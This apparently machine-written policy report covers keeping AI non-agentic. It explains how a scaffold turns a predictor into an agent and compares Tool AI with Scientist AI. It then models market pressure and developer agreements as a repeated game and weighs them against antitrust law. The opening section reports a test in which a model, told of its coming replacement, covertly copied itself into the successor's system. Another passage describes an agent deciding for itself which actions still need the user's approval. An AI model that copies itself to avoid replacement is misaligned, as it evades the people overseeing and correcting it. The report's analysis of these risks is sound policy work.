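# Keeping AI to non-agentic use: mechanisms that could hold the restriction against market pressure

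## What non-agentic use means and how a predictor becomes an agent

In non-agentic use, an AI system only informs or advises, and a person decides on and carries out every action. For example, a person might have a model summarise a contract, or draft a letter that they then send themselves. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and carrying out actions without a person deciding each one. It might find the contract in a mailbox, negotiate a change with the other party and sign it. Some researchers propose that developers and governments restrict the most capable AI to non-agentic use.

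Their main worry is loss of control. Staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any goal, so a capable agent may come to resist correction even though nobody gave it that aim. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out this argument at length, and some experimental evidence supports it. Bengio's *Introducing LawZero* describes a test in which a model with information about its coming replacement covertly copied itself into the system where the new version would run. A model that only answers questions has far less opportunity to act this way.

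Keeping AI to non-agentic use is difficult because agents are worth more to buyers than advisers are. Any one developer gains by selling agents while others hold back, and a user can build one around a downloaded model. Several mechanisms might still hold the restriction in place: agreements among companies, providers' conditions of access, limits set by the websites and banks that agents deal with, legal limits on autonomy, liability, and controls on computing power. How well each can work depends on how small the difference is between a model that answers questions and a system that acts.

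### From predictor to agent

A predictor is a model that only returns an output, such as text or a probability, for a given input. A language model in its plain form is a predictor that computes what is likely to come next in a text. A scaffold is ordinary software that calls a model repeatedly, carries out the actions the model proposes and feeds the results back to it.

Suppose a freelance writer wants to bill a publisher for an article, and has a plain language model and a program of a few dozen lines. The program keeps a log in a text file. The log's opening lines state the goal (the publisher has a correct invoice), list the commands the program can execute (search the mailbox, write a file, send a message, stop), and describe the text that follows as the record of a competent assistant at work.

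1. The program sends the log to the model. A record like this would probably continue with a sensible first command, and the model returns one: search the mailbox for the agreed fee.
2. The program runs the search and adds the result to the log, a message in which the editor agrees to $400.
3. The program sends the longer log to the model. Now the likely continuation is a command to write an invoice for $400. The program writes the file and notes its name in the log.
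4. The next call returns a command to send the file to the editor. The address is out of date, the mail server returns an error, and the program copies the error into the log.
5. With the error in the text, the likely continuation is a search for a newer address, and then a second attempt. This one goes through, the model returns the command to stop, and the program ends.

Let M be the model, E the part of the program that executes commands, and h_t the log after t steps. Each round computes a_t = M(h_t), then o_t = E(a_t), then h_(t+1) = h_t + a_t + o_t, where + means appending text. The rounds repeat until a_t is the command to stop. Throughout, M keeps the parameters it had when the writer used it to finish sentences, and it has no memory of earlier calls.

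Bengio, Cohen and colleagues divide agency into affordances (the range of available actions), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence (knowledge and the ability to reason with it). Here the model supplies only the intelligence. The opening lines of the log contain the goal, and the log also provides the lasting state an agent needs to keep it. The affordances are the program's list of commands. The same researchers warn that their own non-agentic design could become an agent in this way if a user, perhaps inadvertently, repeatedly asked it what an agent would do and carried out the answers.

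A model that returns only probabilities is not much harder to convert into an agent. The scaffold can list candidate commands, query the model for the probability that each would lead to the goal, and execute the one with the highest probability: a_t = argmax_a Q(goal | h_t, a), where Q is the model's estimate.

Agency can also be in the model itself. After training a model on human text, developers usually train it further by rewarding outputs people like, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues count as a source of goal-directedness. How well an agent performs without this further training is an empirical question. Where the agency is matters for a restriction, because a rule on how developers train models could keep goals out of the parameters but would leave the writer's program unchanged. A rule that covers the program has to govern what people do with the model, or the points where the program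 connects to the outside world, such as the mail server.

### Three strengths of restriction

The strictest version is outputs-only, or prediction-only, deployment, in which the model answers and no software acts on the answer. The answers can still influence the world, as when a published election forecast shifts the vote it predicts. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest computing such forecasts for an imagined world in which the system does not exist or has no effect. A person can also get around the restriction by carrying out every answer without reading it, which does the same job as a scaffold, but more slowly.

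A looser version lets software act but requires a person to approve each action. This is a borderline case under the definitions above, because a person still decides each step but no longer performs it. In the writer's program, the change is one extra line that displays the command and waits for approval. Some commercial products already work this way in part. OpenAI introduced its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Dots AI agent* describes OpenAI's own example, in which a dot found that a tester had not billed a publication, prepared the invoice, and submitted it once the tester approved. Users also confirm every payment a dot makes, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

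However, systems tend to ask for approval less often over time, because every prompt takes up the user's time. In a December announcement quoted by PYMNTS in *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026), OpenAI describes as an improvement that dots now ask less often for permission the user has already given, while still checking before important actions. This is reasonable to want from an assistant, but once the software determines which actions are important, the user no longer approves each one.

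The loosest version accepts agents but confines them to a fixed narrow task, such as driving a car or running a laboratory robot. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues think such agents might operate safely if trained only on the task and limited to actions within it, but do not rule out collusion between narrow systems. The confinement is harder to remove when the model doesn't know how to do other tasks. If a general model is instead restricted to a short list of permitted commands, whoever controls the scaffold can lengthen the list.

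### Tool AI and Scientist AI

The two main proposals draw the line in different places. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) attributes the danger to a combination of three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would forbid systems that combine all three at or above the level of the most capable humans. The remaining systems are "Tool AI".

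That still leaves many systems. *Engineering the future*, the essay's chapter on what to build instead, lists examples of the least problematic ones: an auction-bidding bot (autonomous but narrow), a small language model (general but weak) and the Go program AlphaGo (highly capable but narrow). Systems with two of these properties carry more risk and need more management. If a system has some autonomy, Aguirre wants a guarantee that limits its scope of action. He defines a guarantee as a numerical probability of failure with a reason to believe the number, as in other safety-critical engineering. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive. He would enforce the restriction mainly through liability rules and caps on computing power.

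Tool AI is therefore a looser restriction than outputs only, because it allows many narrow agents. The most valuable system it allows, a capable and general "oracle" that only answers questions, is also its weak point. Such a system has two of the three properties and lacks only autonomy, which a user might add from outside, as in the invoice program. When Aguirre published the essay in March 2025, autonomy, including long-range planning, still lagged behind the other two properties, which gave some protection. He also noted that the major companies were putting vast resources into closing that gap.

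Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the Université de Montréal, originated Scientist AI, a design for a system meant to explain and predict without having goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version. An ordinary language model learns to continue human writing and may pick up human drives in the process. To prevent this, the designers would first rewrite the training data so that most statements become records of somebody making a claim. "X" becomes "source S asserted X", and the model has to estimate separately whether X is true. Training then uses a fixed dataset, and no update depends on what happened after someone used a prediction. The model is therefore never rewarded for a prediction's effect on the world, a property the designers call consequence-invariance.

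From these conditions they derive that the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, and C measures how far training can raise that share. They argue that R is tiny, because serious harm would take many coordinated wrong answers, and that C stays small, because nothing in the training signal favours harm. The bound's strength depends on those two arguments, and neither C nor R has been measured yet. There is also no finished algorithm for rewriting the data, only a list of requirements.

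For this report, the limits of the guarantee matter more than the proof. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues exclude, among other things, deliberate misuse and the safety of agentic scaffolds that people build on top of the predictor. They say that the guarantee does not preclude using the predictor as part of an agentic system. Scientist AI thus addresses hidden agency that arises in a model during training. The design does not by itself stop people from openly adding agency through a scaffold, which is the kind of agency the market pays for.

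Bengio does not expect the top AI laboratories to refrain from developing agents. After a talk in April 2025, published as *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a questioner asked how to convince them not to. "We're not going to be able to do that," he replied. He said the companies' survival was at stake and only regulation and governance could change their course. Earlier that year, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he called the pressure to automate work and reduce costs "irresistible", as Goldman (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*.

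This expectation shaped the design of Scientist AI, which has a second role as a guardrail on other people's agents. Before an agent acts, the predictor estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the surrounding software blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a scaffold that proposes to deploy a software patch. Bengio also hopes to eventually build safe agents on the same foundation.

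*Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (Waters, 2025) reports that LawZero, the non-profit Bengio launched in June 2025 to develop the system, began with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* puts Canada's share at C$150 million and Germany's at €100 million. This is a lot of money for a safety project, but OpenAI takes in roughly as much every two days, based on the $10 billion a quarter that Mediasat reports. The difference matters because Bengio holds that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors.

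A guardrail is different from a restriction, and the two may even work against each other. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list the safe deployment of agents among the benefits of their system, so a better guardrail weakens the case for doing without agents. The guardrail also doesn't protect anyone from an agent whose operator never installs it, as with the writer's invoice program.

### The market in December 2026

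Agents are now an ordinary consumer product. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened its Dots agents to subscribers on its $20-a-month plan. A dot runs continuously, acts without waiting for a prompt, and has its own cloud computer for browsing the web. It can connect to more than 4,000 apps and, with permission, sign in to the user's accounts. Mediasat reports that more than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT and 1.2 billion use it every week. These figures indicate how many people Dots could reach, not how many have one.

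Meta launched its rival agent, Muse, on September 8. Within about a month and a half, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to Global News' *Meta's AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that about a quarter of users engage with it daily, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta's Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*. They use it most for shopping, and the company is building capacity to serve more than a billion people.

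A restriction would now take away a product consumers use, along with the tasks they have handed over to it and the accounts they have connected. Two years earlier, most had never tried such a product. How much they would lose depends on how strict the restriction is. An outputs-only rule would turn Dots and Muse back into chatbots. Both could survive a rule requiring approval of each action, but with many more interruptions than their makers want. A narrow-task rule might leave Muse as a shopping agent and cut it off from email and calendars. Global News notes that some employers are already limiting what Muse can access because of security concerns.

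## Why each developer gains by breaking the restriction

Companies already sell agents to millions of people, so a company that stopped selling them would lose customers to any rival that continued. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent researcher Gwern argues that this pressure makes a world of tools unstable. Gwern uses "tool" to mean an AI kept to non-agentic use, which is stricter than Aguirre's "Tool AI". Gwern's argument is that agents act and learn better than tools and can do whatever a tool can, so competition will push tools out.

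### Gwern's argument, premise by premise

Agents act better partly because they don't wait for people. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if a fraction h of a job's time goes to a step that never speeds up, making the rest s times faster makes the whole job 1/(h + (1 − h)/s) times faster, and never more than 1/h times. Suppose a model needs nine minutes to prepare an invoice and its user needs one minute to check it. With a model ten times faster, the job takes 1.9 minutes instead of ten, and the check takes more than half of that time. Gwern's extreme case is high-frequency trading, where no firm could rely on many human checks and stay profitable. People also introduce mistakes. In "advanced chess", where human players team up with chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. From about 2007, teams increasingly lost through human errors, some as trivial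 as a misplaced click.

The best reply uses the same formula. Approval is a small burden where h is small, and much valuable work is held up by something other than the model or the person who approves its output. One of Gwern's examples of a tool is a model that predicts which chemicals will make useful drugs and leaves the trials to doctors. The trials take years whether a person or an agent orders them, so a ban on agents would hurt a drug company much less than a trading firm. Gwern's argument is strongest for frequent, low-stakes chores such as shopping and email, which are what consumers buy agents for.

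Gwern gives more weight to the claim about learning, which is less familiar. A learner that picks its own examples needs fewer of them. Suppose numbers between 0 and 1 have one label below an unknown cut-off and another above it. To locate the cut-off to within ε, a learner needs roughly 1/ε random examples, but only about log₂(1/ε) if it can choose the midpoint of the remaining interval each time. For an error of 0.001, it needs about 1,000 random examples or 10 chosen ones. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional strength by predicting the moves in human games, and became superhuman only after it began playing against itself.

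But this kind of agency is mostly harmless. Choosing the next training example, or playing Go against a copy of oneself, happens on the developer's computers, and the developer can still choose to sell only the finished model's answers. Language models also learned much of what they know by predicting a fixed body of text, and most of Gwern's evidence predates them. Gwern's argument is stronger against Scientist AI, whose designers rule out any learning from the consequences of its predictions. That may make it less capable, and nobody will know by how much until someone trains a large version.

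Gwern then gives what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must perform at least as well as the best tool. An agent that does nothing except answer is a tool, so an agent can match the best tool if it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also requires that the agent choose among its options as the buyer would. An assistant with access to the company bank account can do more than one without it, but a sensible employer may still prefer the one without. Because the proof covers only what an ideal agent could do, it doesn't establish how much a cautious buyer would pay for a real one.

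Buyers differ, and some will always choose agents. Gwern expects those buyers to outcompete the rest. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool's own advice may also lead buyers to agents. If a manager asks a capable tool for the cheapest way to process invoices, the best answer may be to let the tool process them. Sales since then support Gwern's prediction. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes the laboratories' turn to agents in 2025 to user demand and investor excitement.

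Drexler (2019) presents the main rival view in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expected general capability to come from a large collection of AI services. A summary from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford group that published his report, describes agents as one class of product among these services and not "a natural or necessary engine of progress". If Drexler is right, a society could advance without agents, but a company would still have to sell what customers want, whether or not progress requires it.

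Gwern also concedes that legal regulation and fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents, although the pressure will remain. This matters more here than any of the replies because it makes the argument a prediction about what happens when nothing opposes the pressure. A restriction's prospects therefore depend on how strong the pressure is compared with whatever opposes it.

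### What an economy without agents would give up

The RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) estimates the stakes for a whole economy by comparing two imagined futures between 2025 and 2045. In "Tool World", narrow AI systems make people more productive but never replace them. In "Agent World", AI can do any job at least as well as a person, and firms create more agents by buying more computing hardware.

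The slow growth of the human population limits production and research in Tool World but not in Agent World. Output in Tool World is Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α), where K is capital, L is the number of workers, A is the level of technology and α = 0.35. In Agent World, L becomes L + ωN, where N is the number of agents and each agent equals ω workers, with ω between 1 and 10. In research, a tool adds between 10% and 90% to a human researcher's output, while an agent counts as between 1 and 20 extra researchers.

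Sytsma simulated both worlds with 1,000 random combinations of the uncertain values. Agent World grew faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year (median 2.6), and by 2045 its GDP was on average about 3.6 times Tool World's. Tool World did slightly better in about 2% of runs, when agents were inefficient and hardware was scarce.

A minority of runs with explosive growth account for much of the 3.6 figure. The median growth rates were 4.6% and 2.0%, and after twenty years at those rates, the faster-growing economy would be only about 1.7 times as large as the other. The gap depended most on how many agents a unit of hardware can support. Sytsma classifies that number as highly speculative, with no direct evidence, and varies it a thousandfold.

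The figures are of limited use for judging a restriction, partly because they assume that agents are safe. Sytsma calculates that tools would make up for the lost growth through 2045 if they had safety or other benefits worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times current annual GDP, depending on how much a planner dislikes risk. He considers this threshold relatively modest, and it is if agents bring even a small chance of a catastrophe that tools would avoid.

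Tool World's systems are narrow as well as non-autonomous, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of giving up autonomy. A general predictor that answered hard questions in every field would belong to neither world. If it tripled a scientist's output, it would far exceed the 10% to 90% that Sytsma allows a tool. The population limit would remain, because people would still have to act on the predictor's answers. But the loss from non-agentic use is probably smaller than his growth gap.

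Most of the gap also comes from using agents for research. Growth rose only slightly when agents made up less than a quarter of the research workforce, but the advantage reached at least 25 percentage points a year by 2045 when they made up 90% or more. In these simulations, a rule that banned autonomous research would give up most of the gain even if it allowed shopping assistants, while a rule that banned only shopping assistants would give up little.

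None of this goes to any particular company, and Sytsma does not model competition. A developer deciding whether to follow a restriction compares its own profits over the next few quarters with its later profits.

### The restriction as a repeated game

A repeated game captures that comparison. Economists use the same kind of game to explain how rival firms can keep prices high without an explicit agreement. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) analyses this behaviour for the European Commission.

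Suppose several developers agree to sell only non-agentic AI. Each earns C per period while all of them comply. A developer that defects, by selling agents while the others comply, earns D per period. After L periods (the detection lag), the others find out and start selling agents too. The agreement then ends permanently, and everyone earns P per period. Assume that D > C > P. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of profit received one period from now.

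Permanent compliance is worth C/(1 − δ). Defection brings D for L periods and P from then on, which is worth (D(1 − δ^L) + Pδ^L)/(1 − δ). Setting the value of compliance at or above the value of defection and rearranging gives the condition for compliance to pay:

δ^L ≥ (D − C)/(D − P)

Suppose C = 10, D = 30, P = 8 and δ = 0.97 per quarter, or a discount rate of about 13% a year. The right-hand side is 20/22, or 0.909, and the condition holds as long as L is below about 3.1 quarters, so the others must discover a defection within roughly nine months. A defector gains 20 a quarter until discovery and then loses 2 a quarter forever. At this discount rate, a permanent loss of 2 a quarter is worth about 67 today, and a little over three quarters of extra profit cancel it out.

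Developers that never joined the agreement, including those that publish open-weight models (models anyone can download and run), may sell agents throughout and take business from the compliers. If this reduces C from 10 to 9, the tolerable lag falls to about 1.5 quarters. If C falls to 8, compliers earn no more than they would after a collapse, so the threat of a collapse deters nobody, however short the lag.

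| Case | C | D | P | δ | Longest tolerable lag, in quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 30 | 8 | 0.97 | 3.1 |
| Outsiders take some business | 9 | 30 | 8 | 0.97 | 1.5 |
| Outsiders take more | 8 | 30 | 8 | 0.97 | none |
| Less patient developer | 10 | 30 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Smaller gain from defecting | 10 | 20 | 8 | 0.97 | 6.0 |
| Harsher penalty | 10 | 30 | 6 | 0.97 | 6.0 |

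A developer's patience matters because the penalty for breaking the restriction comes later than the gain. Bengio's remark that the companies' survival is at stake suggests a low discount factor δ, since a company that may not exist in two years cares little about its profits then. At δ = 0.90, the other developers would have to notice a breach in less than three months for the penalty to deter it.

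### What the game leaves out

The game starts with everyone complying, but in December 2026 the large developers are already selling agents, so they are closer to P than to C. A developer that stopped alone would earn even less, so the present situation also sustains itself. Even if the condition holds by a wide margin, the companies would need to stop at about the same time.

A defector may also keep some of its advantage after the others respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop their technology, up to a full speed of 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g below 1, and a firm that gets ahead of it exposes both firms to a disaster that would end their profits. If each firm sees the other's progress only after a lag L, a firm that secretly switches from speed g to full speed builds a lead of L × (1 − g) and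 keeps it when its rival speeds up. For agents, the equivalent of this lead would be customers who have connected their accounts and don't switch back. In the example above, if keeping these customers raises the defector's earnings after the collapse from 8 to 9, the tolerable lag halves to 1.6 quarters.

The shared disaster, by contrast, gives firms a reason for restraint that the simple game lacks. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is low enough, restraint cannot last at any lag, however short. In a middle range, it can last if the lag stays below a maximum, and when the risk is high, it can last at any lag. But racing by both firms remains an equilibrium at every lag, so fear of disaster might sustain an existing restriction without ever creating one. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk want to stop only if their rivals stop.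 If they cannot observe each other well, they enter a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to give in.

The number of firms is also missing, although it comes first among the factors that Ivaldi and colleagues examine. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), two laboratories each put 11% of their resources into research. With three laboratories, each puts in 50%, and with four or five, each puts in 95%, the model's maximum. The 50% is an assumption used to fit the model, so the steep rise is more informative than the exact percentages. Adding firms would probably have a similar effect for agents, since a larger group has more potential defectors and each has less of the market to lose.

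The numbers would also change over time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies a pause in AI development between two rival states. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret advance takes progressively less time, and each side needs more monitoring to deter the other. In Gan's illustrative example, cooperation is sustainable for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring raises this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes cooperation unsustainable for any length of time. The simple game treats monitoring as free. A non-agentic restriction would also become harder to sustain, because developers would keep improving their predictors, and anyone who put a scaffold around one would have a better agent to sell each year. If D rose from 30 to 50, the tolerable lag would fall from 3.1 quarters to 1.6.

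Finally, people don't always weigh gains against penalties as the formula requires. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up participants and had them choose in each round between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of a setback at the end, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers expected a higher maximum to make people more careful, but found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, people chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent did, and falling behind also tended to encourage it. Individuals in a short game are at best a rough guide to how companies behave, but the results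 suggest that a mere suspicion of cheating could end an agreement, and that raising the penalty may deter less than the formula implies.

### Four ways to make compliance pay

A mechanism can improve the odds of a restriction in four ways, each of which changes a different part of the condition.

A mechanism can cut D, the gain from defecting. For example, if banks and websites turned unapproved agents away, a defector would have less to sell. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that the most stable agreement between states is the one that gives the first defector the smallest advantage. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, removing the reward for outpacing rivals reduces the share of resources spent on research from 50% to 0.33%.

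Raising the penalty extends the tolerable lag before discovery. Lowering P from 8 to 6 extends it as much as lowering D from 30 to 20, because the penalty lasts forever while the gain ends with discovery. A one-off fine of about 67 on discovery has the same effect and, unlike the collapse of the agreement, falls only on the violator. Collapse also hurts the companies that complied, so they may prefer to overlook a violation.

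Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, inside AI companies so that rivals learn about a new system before its release. This could shorten the time between a developer breaking the restriction and its rivals finding out. Consumer agents are easy to spot because a company has to advertise them, but agents that a developer uses only internally, for instance in its own research, could stay hidden for much longer.

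It can also shrink the group outside the agreement, which keeps C up. In the example, once outsiders' agents have pulled C down to P, neither faster detection nor a smaller D makes compliance the better choice, and only an added penalty such as a fine still can.

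## Agreements among AI companies and antitrust law

The most direct way to keep AI non-agentic would be for developers to agree with each other not to sell agents. Economists know a good deal about such agreements from cartels, in which rivals also promise to hold back sales that each would profit from. In a 2006 review, the economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow found that cartels lasted about five years on average, although many collapsed within a year and some survived for decades.

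### What a working agreement needs

In 1992, the main producers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, agreed on a price. A price war followed within a year, since any of them could win customers with a secret discount. The cartel worked better once each company had a sales quota. The companies reported their monthly sales to one member, Ajinomoto, and a company that ended the year over its quota was supposed to buy lysine from one that had fallen short. Each quota was a number, there were only five companies to watch, and the remedy cost the violator more than anyone else. Law enforcement eventually stopped the cartel, after an executive at one of the companies had recorded its meetings for the FBI.

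A rule against agents is harder to write than a quota. Suppose five developers agree not to sell software that carries out a model's actions without a person's approval. A member could still sell access to its model through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to a model on the provider's computers, and leave another company to sell the software that carries out the actions. Or it could ask the user to approve a hundred actions at once. Members would argue over whether these were breaches, and those who thought others were interpreting the rule too loosely would do the same. A rule would probably work better if it named features that an outsider can check, such as whether a product keeps working while the customer is away.

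Members also have to notice breaches. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that cartel members detect secret price cuts mainly by losing customers they expected to keep. But weak demand can also reduce a firm's sales, and Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in 1984 that firms that can't tell the two causes apart must sometimes retaliate when nobody has cheated, because otherwise cheating would be safe. AI developers would have this problem with large corporate contracts, whose terms are private. A developer that lost a bank's business wouldn't know whether its rival had offered an agent or just a better model.

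Agents that a developer uses only internally would be even harder to detect. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests, which other countries could not detect from a distance. Developers might likewise have to limit their agreement to products on sale. That would exempt autonomous research, which produces most of the economic gain in Sytsma's simulations and accounts for a large part of the safety concern.

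Levenstein and Suslow found that newcomers and members' failure to renegotiate when conditions changed did more damage to cartels than cheating did. An agreement to restrict agents would be very vulnerable to both, because a newcomer needs only a good downloaded model and a scaffold, and the technology changes every few months. Cartels have sometimes dealt with newcomers by buying them out or by persuading a government to exclude them. Developers could not buy out everyone who has downloaded a model, so they would need the government to exclude newcomers.

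### From the 2022 practices to the White House Accord

AI companies have published joint rules before. In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI and two smaller developers, Cohere and AI21 Labs, released *Best practices for deploying language models*. They recommended that providers prohibit harmful uses, document their models' weaknesses and share what they learned. To enforce usage rules, they suggested measures such as content filters, monitoring and approval of customers' applications before release. Requiring approval could have restricted agents, because a provider that reviews every application can refuse the ones that act on their own.

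In March 2023, when OpenAI opened the model behind ChatGPT to outside developers, it stopped reviewing applications before launch and credited better automated monitoring for the change. The 2022 document it had published with Cohere and AI21, which the three companies called preliminary, provided for no inspections or penalties, so the other two had no agreed way to respond. Later in 2023, OpenAI joined Anthropic, Google and Microsoft in founding a new industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, without Cohere or AI21. The practices survived mostly where individual providers chose to include them in their own terms of use.

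The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the most prominent agreement so far. President Donald Trump and six executives signed it on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists five from AI developers (Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and xAI's Elon Musk) and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. They committed their companies to four layers of control:

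1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and guard against unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

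None of this limits anyone's agents, because the wording quoted in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* concerns models that access systems "in unintended ways". An agent that signs in to a customer's bank account at the customer's request is working as intended. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI unveiled a new personal assistant on the day its president signed.

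Even if the signatories added a rule on agents, the accord would do little to enforce it. Trump called the accord morally binding and told the companies to police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says it sets up no common auditor or single testing method. The outside evaluators report to each company's own board, so rivals wouldn't necessarily learn of a breach. Amodei has compared evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors governments station inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because governments back them with serious penalties.

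According to Hindustan Times, Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, AMD's Lisa Su and two Palantir executives attended the meeting but did not sign the accord. Microsoft and Amazon both sell tools for building agents and rent out the computers that run them, so an agreement on agents without them would leave businesses with an easy alternative. The most useful part of the accord for a future restriction is probably the promise to meet regularly and set standards, because the companies could use those meetings to negotiate a rule if the law let them.

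### Why an agreement not to sell agents is legally risky

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains the two ways courts apply it. Some agreements between competitors, including price fixing and "naked" limits on output, are illegal per se, meaning courts condemn them without examining their effects. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The firm thinks a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court considers illegal per se.

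An agreement not to sell agents is closer to a naked restraint than the agreements to slow the development of new models that Holland & Knight were writing about, because it withdraws a product that already has a price and millions of customers. Even under the rule of reason, courts might not count safety in its favour. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether they were right, because the rule of reason does not allow a defence that competition itself is harmful. Developers who argued that competition in agents endangers the public would be making much the same defence.

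AI companies would have a better antitrust defence if the restriction were a small part of a real collaboration. For example, five companies might build a shared testing programme and each agree not to release an agent until testing was complete. A court would be more likely to apply the rule of reason to such an agreement, though a test that no agent could pass would look like a ban.

Antitrust law also makes the agreement harder to enforce. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats exchanges about vulnerabilities, incidents and defences as less risky than talks about release timing, deployment conditions and the pace of innovation. To police a ban on agents, the companies would have to discuss the riskier subjects. The sales reports that held the lysine producers' cartel together were also good evidence against it. A company also could not sue a partner for breaking the agreement,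 since courts do not enforce illegal agreements.

Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. If a court decided that losing access to agents cost each of 100 million subscribers $1 a month, a year's damages would be $1.2 billion, or $3.6 billion after tripling. Only companies that had joined the agreement would owe these damages. In the repeated game, antitrust law therefore lowers the profit from compliance, so breaches of the agreement must be detected sooner for it to hold.

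### The September 2026 lawsuit and the argument over a waiver

Four subscribers to AI services are testing in court how far antitrust law reaches. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, the subscribers, who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that a coordinated slowdown reduces the value of a subscription. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself.

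The plaintiffs' weak point is proving that there was an agreement. Four executives endorsed an idea in public, but since the Supreme Court's decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must allege more than that rivals behaved alike. If companies signed a promise to stop selling agents, future plaintiffs would not have that difficulty. SpaceXAI tried to leave the case and arbitrate its dispute (Koenig, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, 2026). By November 16, the judge had refused to separate it from the other companies (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 2026). The ruling did not decide whether the companies had agreed to anything.

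Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, added that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The two positions are compatible if they concern different activities. Without a waiver, companies can probably compare test results but probably not decide jointly what to sell, and a waiver limited to conversations might not cover such a decision either.

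Officials have shown little sympathy for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an exemption together, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. Senator Josh Hawley ruled out voting for an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open and offered to meet any laboratory with a concrete concern. Aidan Gomez, whose company Cohere had helped write the 2022 practices, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules behind a waiver.

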